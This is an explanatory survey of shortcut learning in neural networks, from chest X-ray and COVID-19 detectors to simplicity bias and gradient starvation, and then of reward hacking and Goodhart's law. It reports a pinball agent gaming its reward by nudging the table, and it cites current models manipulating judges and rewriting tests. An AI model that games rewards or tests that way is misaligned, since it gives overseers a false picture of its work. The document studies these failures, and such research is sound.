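| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
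| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates moved apart, the score at the training hospitals rose and the score in Indiana fell. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but this experiment is much stronger evidence than an ordinary drop at a new site, because the researchers controlled how well the hospital predicted the disease and the networks' apparent skill changed with it.

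A model used in only one hospital may still have this problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

Many of the first COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from a public collection assembled from scientific figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance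 on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had just as large a gap, so excess capacity was not the cause here. The gap also remained when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Networks trained on the Valencia data also failed on the other dataset, even though all of the Valencia images came from one region. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and particular architectures, and that more data does not necessarily help.

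A drop in performance at a new site shows that the model relied on something that did not carry over, but not what it was. A good score at a new site is only weak evidence that the model avoids shortcuts, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. It could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex at both of their sites. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both, a model could score above chance by recognising men.

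### Examining what drives the output

Researchers can also expose shortcuts by looking at how a model treats individual inputs. They often call shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. Steinmann and colleagues recount that Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

The best-known machine version involves pictures of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that does not use a neural network, and the other was a pretrained deep network. Both recognised horses very accurately.

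Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier. The method works backwards from a classifier's output for one picture, dividing that output among the parts that produced it until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output and are shown as a heatmap over the picture. The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source.

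When they then cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier could no longer recognise the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. Finding a shortcut in a dataset therefore doesn't establish that a model uses it, since both classifiers had learned from the same tagged pictures and only one depended on the tag.

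The deep network had a different shortcut, which nobody had noticed when checking heatmaps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with an automated method that groups similar heatmaps across a whole dataset. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the borders, where the software had added padding to make each picture square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network treated it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the pictures were padded strongly affected the network's output.

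The same technique exposed a case of specification gaming. An agent trained to play the Atari game Pinball reached scores beyond human level, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The agent was nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after a few strong nudges.

DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to examine their COVID-19 networks. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear, but others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, or the marker for the patient's left or right side. The style of this marker differed between the sources of positive and negative images. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell almost 300-fold for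 the positive one. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a CycleGAN to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. It altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The COVID-19 networks usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. They conclude that the CycleGAN had changed most of the features the networks used. That conclusion may be too strong, because a CycleGAN can also make changes that people cannot see, as Chu and colleagues found with the aerial photographs.

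Heatmaps can suggest that a model is using a shortcut, but they are weak evidence on their own. They show where a model finds its evidence, and a highlighted lung could mean disease or a scanner quirk that affects the whole image. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, a model could identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence from each of about 73% of the regions in a typical NIH image, so there was no single suspicious spot to find. Cutting out, pasting or swapping a feature gives stronger evidence because it shows that the feature changes the output, but one edited image doesn't show how much of the model's overall accuracy depends on that feature.

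### Where in the network a shortcut forms

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the network layers responsible for shortcuts. They introduced shortcuts into three image datasets. They added a handwritten digit indicating the correct class to the corner of small photographs, placed birds on matching backgrounds as in Waterbirds, and selected celebrity photographs so that gender predicted hair colour. Each dataset had a clean version, in which the shortcut feature did not help predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it matched the label on up to 127 of every 128 images.

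They divided four modest-sized image networks into six consecutive blocks, the last of which is a single layer that turns the network's features into an answer. A network trained on skewed data makes more errors on a clean test than one trained on clean data. To find which blocks cause the extra errors, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained hybrid networks, with some blocks learning from clean images and the rest from skewed versions of the same images. They defined two quantities for the early blocks:

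- **Spurious feature encoding** is the error of a fully skewed network minus the error of a hybrid with clean early blocks and skewed later ones. It measures how much the early blocks encourage the later ones to use the shortcut.
- **Core feature forgetting** is the error of a hybrid with skewed early blocks and clean later ones, minus the error of a fully clean network. It measures how much useful information the early blocks have lost.

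Tsoy and Konstantinov moved the boundary one block at a time to measure how much each block added to the shortcut, and found that no single block accounted for all of it. In their summary, shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. Their results for pretrained networks clearly show the forgetting in deep layers. With the stronger skew and the optimiser they report most fully, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in every combination of dataset and network.

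The encoding happened mainly in the middle of the network or later, so "shallow" is a less accurate description of it. For the digit, one network did about 80% of its encoding in the second and third blocks, while in the other three the fourth block contributed the largest share, between 46% and 72%. For gender and hair colour, the fifth of the six blocks contributed around 60% in all four networks. The first block contributed little in any of them.

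A network that "forgot" the core feature had not necessarily lost it. On the bird images, a ResNet-18 network had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Its last layer accounted for 67% of this increase, so a hybrid with only that layer trained on clean images would have an error rate of about 7.4%. The earlier blocks had therefore kept most of the information needed to recognise the birds, despite learning from skewed data, but the skewed last layer did not fully use it.

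## Why gradient training picks the easier feature

Nobody can list every feature in a photograph or measure how hard each one is to learn, so it is hard to tell why Tsoy and Konstantinov's bird network left useful information unused. Researchers have therefore built artificial datasets in which they control both the features and their difficulty. Networks trained on these datasets tend to rely on simpler features before, or instead of, more complex ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

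### One simple feature against many complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on examples made of 50 numbers, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The simplest feature lay between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so a rule based on it needs four thresholds. The researchers also rotated the data at random so that no single input to the network contained the simple feature by itself.

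A network with perfect accuracy on these data could be using any or all of the 50 features. To find out which, Shah and colleagues replaced the simple number in each test example with the one from another example drawn at random. The new values looked normal but carried no information about the label, so a network that depends only on the simple number should do no better than guessing. They also did the reverse, keeping the simple number and randomising the other 49. If the outputs stay the same, the network is ignoring all 49 of those features.

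Networks of three different designs behaved this way. Randomising the simple number reduced their ranking of positive and negative examples to chance, while randomising the other 49 left it perfect. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples once the simple feature was removed. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one.

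The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits from MNIST above photographs from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. Four well-known image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and replacing the vehicle with a random one made no difference. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

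A bias towards one of several equally good features does no harm until conditions change, but in another experiment the bias lowered accuracy immediately. The simple number had random values near zero in 10% of the examples, so the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time. The complex features, with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and fell to about 50% when the researchers randomised the simple number. Such networks reached 100% when that number was left out of the data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not change the outcome.

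Training accuracy in this experiment was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the noisy feature alone allows. The networks had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands that would have explained them.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset. The weights on the simple feature end up larger than those on the complex one by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, even in a very large network. A combination of several independently trained networks still ignored every complex feature.

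The paper offers the wider application of these findings as a conjecture. Some caution is reasonable, because the data was designed so that the features were cleanly separate and one was much simpler than the rest. Networks trained on real images often rely less exclusively on one feature. For example, the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues studied responded to the lungs as well as to the markers at the edge of the picture.

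### Predictivity and availability

Counting thresholds does not explain why a network would use the background of a photograph instead of the bird in front of it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work often mixed together. Predictivity is how often a feature agrees with the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use the feature.

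To vary the two independently, they generated each example from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number's sign matched the label with a chosen probability, called the feature's predictivity. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 inputs in a random direction, and added the results. Amplifying a feature makes it a larger part of the input without making it more predictive.

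Even an ideal classifier would partly rely on the shortcut here, because the shortcut does predict the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how closely a network's answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier. The difference, which they call the shortcut bias, is zero when the network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does and positive when it relies on it more.

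When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. They also favoured a less predictive shortcut if it was amplified enough. In one case, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut was amplified 64 times as strongly. On these data, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias.

The bias also depended on the activation function, the operation that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Networks that used ReLU or tanh, another nonlinear function, had a clear bias, while linear networks, whose units pass on the sum unchanged, had much less. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias.

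In images, an object's size can amplify the feature it carries. Hermann and colleagues made pictures containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each encoding one feature. A standard image network relied on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. In a photograph of an animal, the background usually covers more area than the animal does, which may be one reason networks use the background to classify the animal.

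They found some support for this on Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background matched more often, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Removing patches of the background, removing its colour or enlarging the bird each made the networks more accurate on those pictures. Label statistics cannot explain these improvements, because the researchers changed only how easily the networks could use the background.

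Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ, which increases with predictivity, is the distance of its class averages from zero before amplification. The network can therefore be more sensitive to a less predictive feature if that feature's amplification is high enough, and when two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. The same derivation gives no such bias for linear networks. Both results rely on approximations, including the assumption that examples of each class lie close together.

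### A worked example

These experiments show which feature the model ends up using, but not how individual updates produce that result. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) traces the updates in a problem small enough to analyse completely. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that computes each update from a batch of examples.

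Each input is a list of d numbers, every one of them +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature and equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The other d − 3 numbers are coin flips. A smaller λ means a stronger shortcut and a smaller minority group. With λ = 0.1, a typical set of 1,000 examples looks like this:

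| x₁ | x₂ | Label y | Examples with x₃ = y | Examples with x₃ = −y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 225 | 25 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 225 | 25 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 225 | 25 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 225 | 25 |

The spurious feature agrees with the label in 900 examples and disagrees in 100, so its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Of the 500 examples with x₁ = +1, half have the label +1 and half have −1, so the correlation between x₁ and the label is 0. The same is true of x₂. x₁ and x₂ predict the label only in combination.

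The network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the sum multiplied by an output weight a. Otherwise it outputs zero. The network's output f(x) is the average of the units' outputs, and its answer is the sign of f(x). All weights start very small, so f(x) is close to zero for every example, and every example has the same influence on the first updates.

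In those updates, gradient descent changes a unit's weight on an input xₖ in proportion to the average of a·y·xₖ over the training examples, counting examples where the unit is off as zero. With many inputs, no single one has much effect on whether the unit is on, so the unit is on for about half of the examples regardless of x₁, x₂ and x₃. That average is then about a × ½ × 0.8 = 0.4a for x₃ and about a × ½ × 0 = 0 for x₁ and x₂.

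The update for x₁ is small but not zero, since otherwise the network could never learn XOR. Suppose a unit with a positive output weight starts with a slightly positive weight on x₂. It is then on a little more often when x₂ = +1, and in those examples y = −x₁. The weight on x₁ therefore moves in the negative direction, which pushes the weight on x₂ further up. The size of the update depends on how much a single weight affects whether the unit is on. With 100 inputs and typical starting weights, a rough calculation gives an update of about 0.04a for x₁, a tenth of the update for x₃. The ratio between the two updates grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

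The head start then compounds. As the weight on x₃ grows, gradient descent also increases the size of the unit's output weight a, which makes the next update to the weight on x₃ larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the weight on x₃ grows exponentially in this phase. The XOR weights can also grow by a similar percentage at each step at this point, but they start too far behind to catch up. Soon x₃ determines nearly every answer, and with λ = 0.1 the network is right about 90% of the time overall but almost never on the minority group.

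### Why learning then stalls

So far the core feature is only late. It falls further behind because of the logistic loss, the standard loss for problems with two classes. An example's margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the output moves further to the correct side. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and an example's influence on the next update is 1/(1 + eᵐ):

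| Margin | Influence on the update |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

The majority examples also contain the XOR pattern, so a network could learn it from them. But once the network classifies them correctly using x₃, their influence on training shrinks. At a margin of 4, each has about one twenty-eighth of the influence it had at the start. Nine tenths of the data then contribute almost nothing to learning the XOR pattern, which the network has not yet learned.

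Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) called this effect gradient starvation. According to Hermann and colleagues' summary of that paper, minimising the usual classification loss can lead a network to capture some predictive features and miss others. The effect fits the first experiments by Shah and colleagues well. In those experiments the simple feature always predicted the correct label, so there was no minority group, and every example could lose its influence before the network had learned anything about the complex features.

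The XOR problem has exceptions, and these minority examples push the weight on x₃ back down. While the network follows x₃, their margins are about as negative as the majority margins are positive, so each minority example has an influence close to 1. With λ = 0.1, the two groups balance when 0.9/(1 + eᵐ) = 0.1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so a network that used only x₃ would stall at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Its majority margins could settle at 4 or above only if the minority made up less than about 1.8% of the data.

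For this reason, the paper's main theorem assumes that the minority shrinks as the number of inputs d grows, with λ falling faster than 1/log d. The theorem also sets conditions on the learning rate η, the number of hidden units, the size of the starting weights and the batch size. If these conditions hold, then after on the order of log(d)/η updates, the network's accuracy is almost certain to be close to 1 on the majority group and close to 0 on the minority group. These accuracies approach 1 and 0 as d grows.

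A network can learn XOR in about that many updates when x₃ is an independent coin flip, so the failure is not caused by too little training to learn the core feature on its own. Memorising the exceptions does not explain it either, because every batch consists of new examples.

The theorem describes the network at only one point in training, so it doesn't establish what would happen with longer training. It also concerns growing d, so it doesn't give a threshold for how small λ must be for a fixed d. LaBonte and Muthukumar illustrate the phases with a run that had 100 inputs and λ = 0.1. The weights on x₃ rose quickly and then levelled off, while the XOR weights stayed small.

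### When exceptions remain common

The outcome can differ if λ stays constant, though LaBonte and Muthukumar give only preliminary evidence for this, from simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with a larger minority, the weights on x₃ rose past the balance point and then fell again. This weakened the suppression of the core feature, and several units began to learn XOR after about 500 updates. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

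The hidden units divided into two separate sets, one responding to XOR and the other to the spurious feature x₃, and the second set remained even after the network had learned the correct rule.

The simplified calculation estimates how long the core feature needs to catch up. It considers a single unit whose weight on x₃ has already reached the balance point m* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and whose XOR weight starts at a small value w₀. The XOR weight then overtakes the other after about ln(√m*/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)m*η) updates. With w₀ = 0.001 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, the formula gives:

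| Minority share λ | Balance margin m* | Updates until XOR overtakes x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | about 11,400 |

The absolute numbers mean little because the calculation leaves out the other units and some of the feedback between the weights, but the trend is more informative. When the exceptions become ten times rarer, the core feature takes about five times as long to learn, and a second tenfold reduction multiplies that time by almost seven. In practice, training often ends before such a delay is over.

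In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group accuracy also rose sharply as training continued, but the network saw the same few minority images repeatedly, so it could partly memorise them. The noisy-feature experiment by Shah and colleagues is a more extreme case, because the exceptions there did not lead the networks to the complex features at all. Exceptions push a network towards learning the core feature only if it cannot fit them more easily in some other way.

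If networks learn both features in separate units, correcting a network's reliance on the spurious feature may only require changing how it combines them. Deep Feature Reweighting, a method that retrains just the last layer, depends on this assumption, and LaBonte and Muthukumar regard their simulations as support for it. Their analysis also predicts that rebalancing the groups, which raises λ, will slow the early growth of the spurious feature.

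### Margins

The XOR example explains why a network learns the shortcut first. Another explanation concerns the solution that long training approaches. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still reduce the logistic loss by scaling up its outputs. For linear classifiers, gradient descent then provably tends towards the maximum-margin solution, in which the smallest margin in the training set is as large as possible for weights of a given size.

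A small example shows why this favours an amplified feature. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs that both predict the label perfectly, one with values of ±4 and the other with values of ±1. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 are 4/17 and 1/17, so the larger input supplies about 94% of the output. If the larger input doesn't match the label on a later example, the smaller one cannot outweigh it, and the classifier gets that example wrong.

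This is compatible with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have little bias, because their data were different. Their two classes overlapped, so no rule separated them perfectly and the loss had a single best weighting of the two features. Amplifying a feature then only makes its best weight smaller. The preference appears in the small example because many weightings fit the data perfectly.

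According to a later paper by Lim and colleagues, *Don't blame dataset shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes shortcuts mainly to this tendency towards large margins. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a related result for nonlinear networks. In its data, the features are independent given the label. One feature separates the classes with a single threshold, and any number of others separate them only with a more complicated boundary. Under some technical conditions, if training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it converges to a maximum-margin solution that uses only the single-threshold feature.

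This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' observation that simplicity bias leads to small margins, because the two papers measure margins differently. Shah and colleagues mean the distance an input must move to cross the decision boundary, and a rule combining all 50 features would make that distance larger. Morwani and colleagues mean the size of the output relative to the size of the network's parameters. A complicated boundary uses more of the available parameters, so the simple feature can give the larger margin by this measure.

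Morwani and colleagues also adapted the randomisation test to real images, where nobody has listed the features. They look for a small set of directions in the input that determines the network's output. To check the set, they combine one image's component along those directions with the rest of another image and see whether the output still matches the first image's. If a second network can learn the task from what remains of the images without those directions, the original network was ignoring useful features. They report this pattern on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small set of ordinary photographs.

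### The neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins are not the only cause. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training. The network's remaining error then splits into independent components. If the loss is squared error, each component shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, κ is the component's eigenvalue and t is training time.

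Components with large eigenvalues shrink much faster. If two components have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, then by the time the first has fallen to 1% of its original size, the second is still at 63%. If training stops at that point, the network has learned one feature almost completely but only partly learned the other.

Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks trained on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that share the spurious feature. Features that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also keep more influence after training. In the simplest case, the final weight of a cluster's feature is πc/(v + πc²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, c is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within the clusters.

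With c = 1 and a variance of v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, about 6.5 times the 0.048 that a cluster with 5% gets. If the variance is 0.01 instead, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the larger cluster loses most of its advantage. The shortcut therefore stays dominant only because the examples within each cluster vary. Lim and colleagues point out that the small-variance assumption made by Hermann and colleagues would hide this effect, which may be why Hermann and colleagues find no bias in linear networks while Lim and colleagues do.

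Lim and colleagues test the margin explanation with a penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for shortcuts. The penalty stops margins from growing without limit. They prove that as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the same decision boundary as one trained with a squared-error loss, which does not reward ever-larger margins. That boundary still favours the larger clusters. In small experiments with a nonlinear network, the boundary also moved towards the squared-error one. Margins therefore affect the result, but the shortcut remains even when the loss does not reward increasing them.

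The evidence from real images is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured how well different labellings of Waterbirds and of celebrity photographs matched the large-eigenvalue components in a pretrained network. The "shortcut labels" matched better than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, so some agreement was expected.

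### Simple functions and changes to the architecture

A third explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions before training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that random settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. If many functions fit the training data, a search through the parameters is then more likely to arrive at a simple one, whatever method it uses.

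If this is right, a different architecture should have a different bias under the same gradient descent. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function. They defined each new function by about 50 points joined by straight lines and tuned it in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the function held fixed. The outer loop adjusted the function to improve the trained network's accuracy on separate validation data.

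Teney and colleagues used this method on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs, much like those of Shah and colleagues but with ten classes. In the training images, both parts predicted the label. A network with ReLUs used only the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one using validation images in which only the digit was informative and the other using images in which only the photograph was. Each function shifted the network towards the corresponding part, although the training images and method were the same.

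The bias is therefore not an inevitable result of gradient descent. Teney and colleagues also examined networks trained on tabular data, such as records of electricity prices. They changed the trained parameters at random and measured how complex the resulting functions were. Changes to the most accurate network, which applied learned activation functions to its inputs, produced much more complex functions than changes to the others. This fits the idea that an architecture determines which functions are common among its possible parameter settings.

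Simplicity bias is often useful, however. On ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions improved little on ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already widely used. The learned functions helped more on tasks where a small change in the input can abruptly change the answer. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees.

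The new activation functions did not eliminate the shortcut in the collages either. The network tuned for photographs was still less accurate on them than one trained on data in which only the photograph predicted the label. The researchers also had to stop its training early, because with enough further updates it came to rely mainly on the digit again. To find the activation function, they needed validation images in which the digit did not predict the label, so they had to know in advance which feature was the shortcut.

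## Why reward optimisation finds the loophole

An agent learns only how much reward its own behaviour earned. If a loophole earns the same reward as the intended behaviour, the training signal doesn't distinguish between them, and if the loophole earns more, the signal favours it.

Let R be the proxy reward and R* the true reward. A policy's value under either reward is the average total it collects in an episode (one run of the task). Training searches for policies with a high value under R. Whether these policies also have a high value under R* depends on how the two rewards are related among the policies the search reaches.

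### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people put pressure on them to control something. In reward optimisation, the regularity is the correlation between R and R*, and the pressure is the search for a higher R.

Suppose a racing agent could follow any of 1,000 policies. Of these, 200 complete no laps, 200 complete one, and so on up to four. R* is the number of laps, and R is a score of 10 points per lap. However, two of the policies that complete no laps have found a spot where they can collect 60 points. Over all 1,000 policies, the correlation between R and R* is 0.98. The averages change as follows when only the policies with the highest R remain:

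| Policies kept | Average R | Average R* |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20.1 | 2.00 |
| Top 400 | 35.2 | 3.49 |
| Top 200 | 40.2 | 3.96 |
| Top 10 | 44.0 | 3.20 |
| Top 2 | 60.0 | 0 |

Moderate selection for R nearly doubles the number of laps, but extreme selection reduces it to zero. A designer who checked the score against a random sample of policies would probably see a perfect match, since only one policy in 500 is an exception.

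The outcome depends on the kind of error in R. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. For example, if the goal and the discrepancy are both normal, independent and equally variable, a policy that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than average, so a higher score still means a better policy. If the discrepancy has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. A loophole in a game is an error of this second kind because it is rare and very large.

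In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- **Regressional:** R is an imperfect measure of R*, so selecting for R also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** The search leaves the range in which R and R* were correlated, as in the last rows of the table.
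- **Causal:** R and R* are correlated, but raising R does not raise R*. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers are both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not improve it.
- **Adversarial:** Someone, or the agent itself, deliberately manipulates R.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to handle, because a designer can estimate the error and allow for it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since behaviour may change sharply as a system is scaled up. The experiments in the 2022 paper on reward models were not expected to capture the adversarial variant, because the models were too weak for such strategies. That assumption is no longer safe, because *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating the judge and rewriting tests among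 the exploits of current models.

### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when the failure that Goodhart's law warns about is impossible. They call a pair of rewards, R and R*, hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that π′ has a higher value than π under R but a lower value under R*. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher value under R never lowers the value under R*.

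"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. The true reward R* is the total worth of the rooms cleaned, and the robot is trained on a proxy reward R. The pair is hackable if a change in the robot's behaviour can raise R while lowering R*. If R gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If R gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair is hackable. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen then gives R = 0 and R* = 2, so switching to the attic alone raises R to 1 and lowers R* to 1.

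Ignoring small differences in value is also safe in some cases and unsafe in others. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward R of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, R is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more reward than the kitchen (2 versus 1) but are worth less (2.5 versus 3).

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. The first proxy, for example, rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. On average it gets R = 0.9 and R* = 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, R rises to 1 and R* falls to 1.

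Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem considers all policies that choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Over this set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that ranks policies differently from R* is therefore hackable, unless it gives every policy the same value and so is useless as a training signal.

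The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in how often it does things. If F(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, then

value = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Among the directions in which visit counts can change, R increases fastest along a fixed vector c, and R* along a fixed vector c*. If θ is the angle between c and c*, a small step in the direction c/|c| − c*/|c*| changes R in proportion to |c|(1 − cos θ) and R* in proportion to −|c*|(1 − cos θ). The step therefore increases R and decreases R* unless θ = 0.

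Such a step always leads to another policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability, because the starting policy's visit counts can then move slightly in any permitted direction. Hackability is therefore avoidable only if the two directions coincide, which means the two rewards rank policies the same way, or if one direction is zero, which means that reward is constant.

Skalse and colleagues show that this problem remains even if we consider only policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that rarely act at random. Both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

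A finite set of policies is different, because a small change to one policy usually doesn't produce another policy in the set. For any R* and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to R*. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually rotate the direction of R* towards one that would reverse the order of two policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the rotation stops at the tie. This guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but a designer may still choose a hackable one, as the attic example shows.

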